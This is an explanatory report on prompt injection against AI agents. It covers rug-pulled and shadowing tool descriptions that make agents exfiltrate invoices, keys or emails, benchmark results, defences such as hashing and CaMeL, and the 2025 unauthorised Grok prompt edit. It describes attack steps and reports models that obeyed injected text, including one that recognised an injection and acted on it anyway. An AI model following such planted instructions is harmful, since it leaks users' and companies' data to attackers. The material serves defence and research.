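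On the open web, the attempts can also come from different agents visiting one page. The attacker writes the text once and pays nothing extra for each visit. If 10,000 agents with payment tools read the page and each has a 1% chance of obeying the text, the attacker can expect about 100 payments, or $300 at the price in Zscaler's example. This average holds even if the outcomes are not independent, but the actual total may be far from it because many of the agents probably run the same few models. A page could collect from a large number of agents if it works on a popular model, and almost nothing if it doesn't.

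### Training and filtering

Developers defend against planted text mainly by training models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources and by putting filters around the model. Anthropic uses one filter to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In Claude Code's default mode, a second filter checks the actions the model requests and blocks those that look dangerous. A hidden request for payment would succeed only if the first filter missed it, the model followed it and the second filter allowed the payment.

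In the coding tests, the filter on incoming text cut Fable 5.1's failure rate by more than three-quarters against both versions of Shade. Its effect on other models was less consistent. Against the stronger version, it cut Opus 5's failure rate from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Sonnet 5's, without extended reasoning, only from 40.30% to 37.51%. It made no difference to Fable 5.1 in the computer-use test, where only two attacks had succeeded without it.

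Filters have the same problem as Google's scan, which is that most web text resembling an injection is an article about injection or something equally harmless. A filter strict enough to catch more attacks would also interrupt an agent researching computer security. The $3 licence is hard to catch because a request to buy a software key doesn't look much like an attack.

Published defences have generally done worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of known attacks. Willison argued in January 2025 that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security, since an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs only one success to steal private data. His argument is strongest where one failure does serious harm that can't be undone, as when an agent leaks a company's confidential files. It is too harsh for some uses of a filter, since an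 agent with a small budget could lose $3 occasionally and still be worth using.

### Whether the problem can be solved

By January 2025, Google had written that no single defence against prompt injection would be enough, in a post that Willison quotes. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection may never be fully "solved", according to the blog post *Indirect Prompt Injection*. OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called it unsolved in June 2026.

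Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the chance that a fixed set of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, a large gain for one new version. This is consistent with what OpenAI and Fogel say, because they are talking about whether the rate can reach zero and stay there against people who keep looking for new attacks. Training makes a model less likely to confuse instructions with data, but it doesn't separate the two. Shade's success rate jumped after more training, which is a reason to expect some of the low figures to rise when better attackers come along.

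For an operator, the practical issue is how much harm one successful attack would do. A failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for an agent that compares prices and asks before buying anything, but it would be alarming for one that reads thousands of web pages a day, has a company's payment details and makes purchases that no one checks. Better training and filters can lower the rate for both agents, but the second agent's operator also needs to restrict what it can do after reading hostile text, by requiring approval for payments or using a system design such as CaMeL.

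## An approved tool whose description is changed later

An agent has to open a web page before the page can mislead it, but a tool's description is normally in the agent's context from the start. The operator has also usually chosen the tool. On 30 June 2026, Microsoft published an example in which a company approves an outside tool and its developer later rewrites the description.

Microsoft uses this example to illustrate an attack pattern and names no affected organisation. It says the techniques were "observed in 2026" against a growing range of business agents but gives no details of any case, so outsiders can't tell how closely the example follows a real attack.

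### The invoice agent

In the example, a finance team uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, to make an agent that helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can look up the company's approved suppliers and use Outlook email. It also has a tool from an outside developer that checks suppliers' bank details against an external database. The person in charge of the service reviews and approves the outside tool, but nobody does a separate security review.

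Later, a developer updates the outside tool. Its name and the summary users see stay the same, but the description the model receives has a new requirement, presented as part of a fraud check. The agent must collect the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and send the summary with its usual request. If the company's settings don't require new approval for a changed description, the new text takes effect without anyone reading it.

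An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, which the analyst is allowed to see, and includes the summary in its call to the outside tool. The tool's server returns a believable answer and passes the summary to the attacker.

The agent has permission for every step, so a company's default security settings might not trigger an alert. Microsoft places the example under two entries in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of agent risks released in December 2025. The cause falls under agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), which concern the outside software and services an agent depends on, and the result falls under tool misuse (ASI02).

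### How a new description reaches the agent

The owner of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can still change its tools' descriptions after the server has been approved. Under the MCP specification, a server that supports change notices should send one to every client that has subscribed to them.

The notice a server sends when a tool changes doesn't identify the change. In the official TypeScript software kit, editing a description sends the same short message as disabling a tool, according to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolsCapability*, the equivalent page for the C# kit, describes the notice as a way for clients to refresh their stored lists of tools. Neither page describes it as a request for approval. An attacker who controls the server could also choose not to send it.

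Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol specification has required each list of tools to include a hint about how long a client may reuse it, which is five minutes in the specification's example. None of the other changes that Model Context Protocol (2026) lists for that revision adds a check that a tool's description is still the one the operator approved.

The protocol's public registry can't reveal a changed description either, because it doesn't store tool descriptions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found none in the registry's records for 21,643 servers. The registry does store a general description of each server, its software packages and its web address. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan considers such a move the closest visible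 sign of a trusted server turning hostile, but the records would look the same if the developer had only changed hosting companies.

Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. An operator who approved a server on its first release would have approved many descriptions that no longer exist.

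### One description can change how an agent uses another tool

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). Its researchers gave the programming agent Cursor a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read the user's private keys, which can give access to other computers, and send them to the tool's server through an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window didn't show the full input, even when expanded, so the user could approve sending the keys without seeing them.

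In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a hostile server with the adding tool. They put text about the email tool in the adding tool's description. When a user asked for an email to go to one person, the agent sent it to the attacker instead. It never called the adding tool. The log showed a call to the trusted email tool, and the changed recipient appeared only in that call's inputs.

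This works because a tool's description can affect how the agent uses other tools. The description of the bank-details tool could therefore affect how the finance team's agent uses Outlook. The team would need to review every connected server, including those that seem unrelated to email.

Invariant Labs called the second attack "shadowing" and used the term "rug pull" for when a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. A rug pull combined with shadowing would be especially hard to notice, because the user would have approved the hostile server long before and would see only trusted tools in use. The company didn't report how many times it ran each experiment, so its results show that the attacks can work but not how often they do.

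### How often models follow a poisoned description

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 model settings on 1,348 cases, using 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers. In each case, the model received a server's genuine tools, one extra tool with a poisoned description, and an ordinary user request. The attack succeeded if the model asked to use a genuine tool for the harmful action, such as reading a private key, even if the poisoned tool never ran.

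The table shows the average attack success rate for each model. The results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | – |
| Phi-4 | 70.2% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 56.5% |
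| Qwen3-235B | 50.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 24.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 14.1% |
| Mistral | – | 8.3% |

The average attack success rate across all settings was 36.5%. Turning on reasoning made every size of Qwen3 more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to exploit because they follow instructions better. Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

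The most effective attacks let the model do what the user wanted but changed a detail, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks meant to make the model use a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% of the time when the user asked for something else.

The researchers also took injections that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Qwen3-8B with reasoning followed only 0.1% of them, compared with 41.8% of the attacks written for MCPTox. The researchers' explanation is that a tool's result is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many and has little effect unless it states when the instruction applies. A model's low failure rate on hostile web pages may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles hostile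 descriptions.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a newer test in July 2026, described in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They tried 45 attacks, 26 of them through tool descriptions, on 18 models in 12 frameworks for building agents. The tools really ran, and they planted a secret and monitored a server to see whether the secret reached it.

Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid trials. The rate varied by model, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. It was 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and about 44% for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The secret reached the researchers' server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. That count understates the danger, because in more than half of the other successful attacks the agent had called a dummy tool that could not have sent anything.

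These rates are lower than many of those in MCPTox, but the difference doesn't measure progress. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the newer test, which suggests that the rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks and the definition of success. Comparisons within the newer test are more useful. The three newest Claude models all had rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's models got worse, with the rate rising from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3.

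Refusals had also become more common, at least for some models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 223 explicit refusals in 530 trials. But in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Shaikh and Montaruli note that their attacks came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training.

Other tests from 2026 are less encouraging. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models carried out the attack in more than 89% of cases, though those five included older models such as GPT-4o. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Misleading descriptions worked less well on the newer group in three of five tests and equally well in the other two. But in one of those three tests, Claude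 Opus 4.6 still chose the malicious tool half the time, compared with 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Promotional wording and routine updates

A tool's description can change what an agent does without containing a harmful instruction. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools that did exactly the same thing. The only substantive difference was that the researchers had edited one tool's description. They tested each pair in both orders because position alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

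The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the tool with the edited description as the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the tool the most effective and urging its use | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Stating that the tool is actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Making the description longer | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Adding an example of how to use the tool | 1.13 | 1.60 |
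| Combining several edits | 12.19 | 11.22 |

A developer could make most of these changes for good reasons. The protocol's guidance recommends examples, and a note that a tool is actively maintained may be true. The models could not check such claims because they chose from the descriptions alone. As Faghih and colleagues point out, nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does.

The choice did no harm in this experiment because the two tools were equivalent. In a company, one tool might cost more than the other or send customer data to a different country. An update that added a sentence of advertising to a tool's description could make the agent switch suppliers, even though nobody had attacked it and the operator had approved both tools. The models date from 2025, so the exact ratios may no longer hold.

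Routine updates can also make an agent perform worse. Liu and colleagues had language models simulate real updates to 123 MCP servers, then tested 12 models on tasks that used the old and new versions. In one example, a train-ticket tool gained an optional minimum price and a note about where to find station codes. Performance on the revised servers fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools reduced performance most, while removing unneeded tools made little difference. The updates changed tools and their inputs as well as descriptions, so wording doesn't explain the whole decline.

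An update can let an agent do more without breaking anything that worked before. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a server for automating mobile phones that added two inputs for local file paths to 37 of its tools. An operator who checked only whether the agent still worked could easily miss such a change.

### Fixing the approved version

A client can detect any change to a tool's description by storing a hash of it, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly differ if even one character changes. When the hash no longer matches, the client can block the tool until someone approves the new version. Invariant Labs recommended this in April 2025 and ten days later released a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions, described in its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). The hash should also cover the tool's inputs, because their descriptions can contain hidden instructions too.

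Comparing tool descriptions over time would have stopped the invoice attack before the analyst asked anything. The check takes little effort, yet Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the 12 set-ups they examined did it. They sent five reports on this and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of an MCP software kit replied that the client's side should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, whose software passes descriptions to models, replied that its library was the wrong place to validate them. Microsoft rejected a report about AutoGen, another of its agent-building products, because an attacker would need to control a server that the documentation already treats as trusted. That reasoning doesn't help the finance team in Microsoft's own example, because the server they trust is the one that becomes malicious.

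A fingerprint can't reveal that a description was already poisoned when the operator approved it, so the client will keep accepting the poisoned version. It also can't detect changes to a tool's code, which a developer can make without changing the description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, includes this second case and a related one in which an attacker compromises other software that the tool depends on. The invoice agent's outside tool needs suppliers' bank details. New code could send those details to a thief, or confirm a fraudster's account as genuine, and the fingerprint of the description would still match.

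If the tool runs on the operator's own machine, the operator can also lock the version of its code and of everything it depends on, but security fixes then have to wait for approval too. The owner of a remote server can replace its code at any time without the client seeing the change. The operator can regularly test the server with questions whose answers are known, such as bank details already confirmed by phone, but these tests won't detect a server that answers correctly while keeping a copy of the data it receives.

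### Reviewing the new text

Once a client has detected a change, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Microsoft advises operators to treat tool descriptions as system prompts and to review changes to them just as strictly. This makes sense because both stay in place across requests and can affect every one. The comparison should apply only to how carefully people review the text, because giving an outside developer's description the same authority as the system prompt would make a poisoned description more dangerous.

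Reviewers need to see the complete old and new text, including characters that are normally invisible. Tools change often, so reviewers may have a lot to read, and they are likely to become less careful after approving dozens of harmless edits. If they review only the servers that have changed most in the past, they will miss changes to others, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry entries for 89 days.

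Software can identify some malicious descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for encoded text, unusual length and wording typical of instructions. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine merely mentioned another tool on the same server, which is normal. The scanner missed attacks that resembled company policy, used another language or didn't use the description at all.

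A scanner or a careful reader probably wouldn't object to the statement that a tool is actively maintained. To find out whether the statement changes what the agent does, an operator could run the same requests with the old and new descriptions and compare which tools the agent calls and what it sends them. This is the best check for accidental changes, but it could miss a deliberate attack. The attacks in MCPTox worked partly because the descriptions stated when an instruction applied, and a test that never creates that situation won't trigger the instruction.

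### Checking outgoing data and asking a person

The remaining defences work on the agent's actions, so they can help even when nobody has noticed a change to the tool. Microsoft, which sells data loss prevention software, recommends using it to inspect what the agent is about to send and block sensitive material. A rule against sending invoice records to the outside server would stop the attack in Microsoft's example. The harness could also stop it with a simpler rule that rejects any input that wasn't in the version of the tool the operator approved, because the invoice summary was sent in an extra input.

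An attacker could respond by putting the summary in an existing text field, or by having the model encode it so that the filter doesn't detect it. Filters also work poorly on data that the tool is supposed to receive, because a supplier's bank details look the same whether the server will check them or steal them. A filter that checks only content also won't detect when the agent sends an ordinary email to the wrong person, unless it also compares the recipient with the one the user named.

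A person may notice the wrong recipient if the agent asks before sending. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but doesn't require, showing users a tool's inputs before the call to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. An incomplete display can make approval almost meaningless, as happened with Cursor's approval window in 2025. The finance analyst would need to see the full invoice summary and where it was going, because a message asking only whether to check a supplier's bank details would look normal.

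Even with a complete display, the analyst may not know which data the tool needs, and if they ask, the agent can give a plausible reason when the hidden instruction is presented as a fraud check. Approving every call would also remove much of the benefit of having an agent, so Microsoft suggests reserving approval for actions with serious consequences, such as sharing financial data outside the company. The operator then has to decide in advance which calls need approval. A bank-details check that used to send one account number might not be included, even after an update lets it send thirty invoices.

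Designs that separate planning from untrusted data, such as CaMeL, can restrict an agent more reliably, but they protect against a changed tool description only if they also treat tool descriptions as untrusted. Tools that a company's own agents write need the same review, because the agent can change both the code and the description.

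## CaMeL, a design that limits what injected text can do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), presents CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Training and filters are meant to stop a model from following hostile text. CaMeL's designers assume that a model will sometimes follow it anyway, so they restrict what the agent can do when that happens.

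CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and which divides an agent's work between two language models. One has the tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees, and accepts that it fixes a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern.

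### Two models and an interpreter

The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program lists the tool calls needed for the task, in order. It can contain conditions and loops, and it uses variables for information the agent doesn't have yet.

The reading model handles tasks that require understanding untrusted text, such as finding an email address in a message. The program calls it like any other function and specifies the type of answer it must return. The answer goes straight into a variable, and the planning model doesn't see it.

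The third part, the interpreter, is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also gives every value labels called capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values keeps the record of their sources, so an address taken from an email is still labelled as coming from that email.

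Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows the call or denies it with a reason. Because the policy is code, an attacker can't use persuasive text to get an exception.

### Sending Bob a document

The paper's main example is a user who asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Someone could plant text in those notes instructing AI assistants to send documents to a different address.

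| Step in the program | What carries it out | What the planted text can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the notes of the last meeting | Notes tool | Nothing |
| 2. Extract the document's name | Reading model | The name |
| 3. Extract Bob's address | Reading model | The address |
| 4. Fetch the document with that name | Drive tool | Which document the tool fetches |
| 5. Send the document to that address | Email tool, after a policy check | The recipient and the attachment, if the policy allows them |

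An ordinary agent would decide what to do next after reading the notes, with the planted text in its context. In CaMeL, the planning model writes all five steps before any tool opens the notes, so the planted text can't add a sixth step, such as searching the user's mailbox for passwords.

Injected text can still make the reading model return the attacker's address at step 3. This is a valid email address, so it passes the check on the type of answer. This is the flaw in the original dual-LLM pattern, where the agent would follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person.

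CaMeL can stop this at step 5. The interpreter has recorded that the recipient's address came from the notes, which are untrusted. In Willison's version of the policy, the email goes out without the user's approval only if the user already trusts the address. The user doesn't already trust the attacker's address, so the interpreter holds the email and can request approval.

Bob's real address would also have come from the notes. If he is a known contact, the email goes out. If he is a new client, the user gets the same question about his address as about the attacker's, and has to work out whether the address is really Bob's.

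The planted text could instead change the document's name at step 2. A policy that checks whether Bob may read the chosen file would block a confidential one but allow any wrong file he may read.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, who also worked on CaMeL, define the guarantee exactly in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The first part of the guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information.

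Let u be the user's request, d the other trusted text, and r₁, r₂, … the results that tools return. An ordinary agent chooses its next action as f(u, d, r₁, …, rₜ), where f is the language model, so a hostile result can lead to any action the agent has a tool for. In CaMeL, the planning model first produces a program p = f(u, d), and the next action is p(r₁, …, rₜ). If the program contains a condition, a hostile result may determine which branch runs, but it can't add a branch.

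Unlike a filter's protection, this protection doesn't weaken when an attacker keeps trying, because the planning model never reads the attacker's text. The reading model can still fail on any attempt, so the guarantee also depends on the interpreter enforcing the policy on every tool call. The interpreter can block only what the policy forbids, so without a policy the attacker would receive Bob's document.

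The two parts do not prevent every harm. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, planted text can make the summary false. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that it could also put an instruction in the summary for the user to follow. Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, also warn about side channels, in which an outsider learns a secret from the agent's behaviour without receiving the secret itself. For example, if the number of times a program requests a web page depends on a confidential figure, whoever runs the site can learn about the figure by counting the requests.

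Labels can also get lost in a longer conversation. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that systems like CaMeL can no longer track a value once it enters the model's conversation as ordinary text.

### If the tool descriptions or system prompt have changed

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that both are trustworthy. Nikolaou and colleagues, whose extension keeps CaMeL's threat model, list the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted too. All of this text helps determine the program, so someone who alters the text can change the plan.

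In Microsoft's invoice example, the planning model would read the altered description and could include the theft of the invoices in its program, which the interpreter would then run. A policy could still block the last step if the invoices were labelled as unreadable by the tool's developer. But the finance team chose that tool to receive suppliers' details, so the team's policy might well be too loose to stop the theft.

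Some values would also have the wrong labels. CaMeLoT trusts anything the planning model writes directly into the program, which is reasonable only if the planning model has read nothing hostile. An address copied from an altered tool description or system prompt would get the same label as one the user had typed. A policy that relied on this label would allow the email, but one that checked the address against a separately stored list of approved recipients could still block it.

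Tallam and Miller object that users can also be tricked into giving an agent a harmful prompt, and they propose screening requests before the planning model sees them. That would bring back a filter that sometimes makes mistakes, though only for the user's own words.

Odersky and colleagues designed their system, TACIT, to rely on fewer trusted parts. It treats the model, the agent's set-up and even the user's request as possibly hostile. The agent has to write its actions in a restricted form of the programming language Scala, and secret data stays in a sealed wrapper. The compiler rejects code before it runs if the code could pass the wrapper's contents to the network, an ordinary file or the agent's own model.

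In a test of TACIT, 11 requests asked for secrets, either openly or under a false pretext. Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in eight cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two. With it, neither model revealed any. The wrapper protects only data that someone has marked as secret, and it doesn't stop altered instructions from making an agent misuse a permission it has.

### Results on AgentDojo

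CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to measure both how useful an agent is and how well it resists injection. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. AgentDojo pairs each task with every attacker goal for the same setting, such as sending money to the attacker's account, which gives 629 security cases.

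AgentDojo has three measures: the share of tasks an agent completes when there is no attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite an attack, and the attack success rate. Ordinary code checks the outcome, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on a language model acting as judge.

In the revised version of the CaMeL paper, the system completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, or about one-twelfth fewer. The first version gave CaMeL's figure as 67%, which some later work still cites. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent on a typical task, because the planning model has to write a program and the reading model has to be called separately.

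Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, describe the success rate of attacks against CaMeL on AgentDojo as near zero. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks. Most of those models were small and cheap, and planning a whole task in advance is probably harder for them. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the drop in completed tasks caused by their own version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable.

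### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because, by Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, and all of them require replanning. Each task also includes a harmless instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a message on a checkout page saying to log in first.

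The table shows some of their results for agents running GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent, which adjusts the agent's permissions as it works | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can revise the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
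| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score means little, since an agent that can't finish any task gives an attacker few opportunities. But the researchers chose only tasks of the kind CaMeL handles worst, so its zero completion rate doesn't predict how it would perform on a typical mix of tasks.

It is also debatable whether an agent should attempt all such tasks. One of AgentDojo's requests is to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address, which lets whoever controls the page decide what the agent does. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more specific requests. CaMeL is least useful for the first kind of request, where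 an ordinary agent is most vulnerable. When a login request appears on a known shop's site, though, most users would want the agent to continue.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who include two of CaMeL's designers, Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, offer a partial answer in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They acknowledge that the approach has fundamental limits when untrusted data specifies the actions themselves, but argue that a planning model can foresee many of the situations an agent will meet, such as a cookie notice or a login page, and write a branch for each.

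They tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and some smaller open models did better than before. Most users would be reluctant to accept an agent that loses over 40% of its performance.

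More branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the program. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement could lead the reading model to report a real one, and the program would then take its cookie branch and click the attacker's link. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies can check a request to send an email, but they are harder to apply to a click, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning. The researchers tested cross-checks against the page's source code and against a second model, and an attacker can fool both.

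### Agents that instruct other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when one agent delegates work to others, giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL isn't enough to stop prompt injection. In their experiment, a coordinating agent got information from a database agent and included it in a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model read planted text from the database. The agent then sent job applicants' details to an outside address.

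The label marking the text as untrusted had disappeared when one agent passed the text to the next, although no agent had broken its own plan. To fix this, the researchers propose sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels on the data.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy for each agent and 0.0% with the new method. The separate copies stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks but failed against one written for this weakness. The researchers used no security policies here, so the results measure only the protection of the plan.

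### Writing policies and asking for approval

CaMeL's designers concede that their system "suffers from users needing to codify and specify security policies", in a passage that Willison quotes. Someone has to decide who may receive which data through each tool, and revise those decisions when the tools change. Tallam and Miller expect a large company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend rules that several tools can use, such as one that allows data to be shared only within the company.

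Each policy also considers only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that lets an agent disconnect a compromised computer only after a specialist approves. CaMeL might run a long analysis before detecting, at the last step, that the plan never asked for approval. CaMeLoT checks the entire program before any of it runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path to the planning model for repair. It may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops to check them.

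The designers also acknowledge that users tire of approving actions. Willison worries that people who see too many requests will agree to all of them, and cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller would let the agent read public or internal information without asking, require a quick confirmation for some changes to the user's own files, and reserve strict approval for actions such as payments and outgoing email. This would reduce the number of requests, but an agent that mostly emails new clients would still ask often.

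Tracking where data came from can reduce the need for approval, because the software can allow an action that no untrusted data has influenced. Microsoft makes this argument for its own research on information-flow control, the older security technique behind CaMeL's labels.

### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that developers could use a related design, FIDES, in the company's Agent Framework. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. According to Foerster and colleagues, FIDES's planning model chooses one action at a time, without seeing the tools' output, rather than writing the whole program in advance.

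Google has adopted less of the design in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, partly inspired by CaMeL. The critic checks each action the agent proposes and can veto any that don't serve the user's request. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly.

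Chrome's main planning model reads web pages, and Parker acknowledges that this leaves it vulnerable to injection. Reading pages lets the agent change its plan as it browses, which CaMeL can't do, but it means giving up control-flow integrity. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task, and the agent is supposed to ask the user's permission before buying something or sending a message. If planted text changes the plan, the user's protection depends on these safeguards and on the critic, a language model that can make mistakes.

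## Changed built-in instructions in Grok and Amazon Q, 2025

CaMeL protects an agent from untrusted text but treats the system prompt as trusted. In three incidents in 2025, the harmful instructions were inside the companies' own products. In May, someone, apparently an employee, edited the system prompt of the chatbot Grok. In July, a code update restored old instructions to Grok, and an outsider added a destructive request to Amazon's programming agent, Amazon Q.

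### The edit to Grok's prompt, May 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. It replies publicly when a user tags it in a post on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the edit unauthorised in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes in full.

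Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. One user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When people complained, Grok apologised and immediately returned to the subject.

xAI never published the wording of the edit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it failed to limit the instruction to relevant questions or whether the model ignored such a limit. Grok said that it had orders to treat the genocide as real, but a model can invent an explanation of its own behaviour.

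xAI already had a review process for prompt changes and said that the edit had "circumvented" it. The company didn't explain how, or name the person responsible. It had blamed an employee once before, in February, when Grok's prompt shielded Musk and Donald Trump from being named as major sources of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said of an earlier edit that the employee had thought it would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes the post, which Babuschkin later deleted.

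The South Africa replies had apparently stopped by Thursday 15 May. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* notes that xAI gave its explanation that night, nearly two days after the edit. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### The return of retired instructions, July 2025

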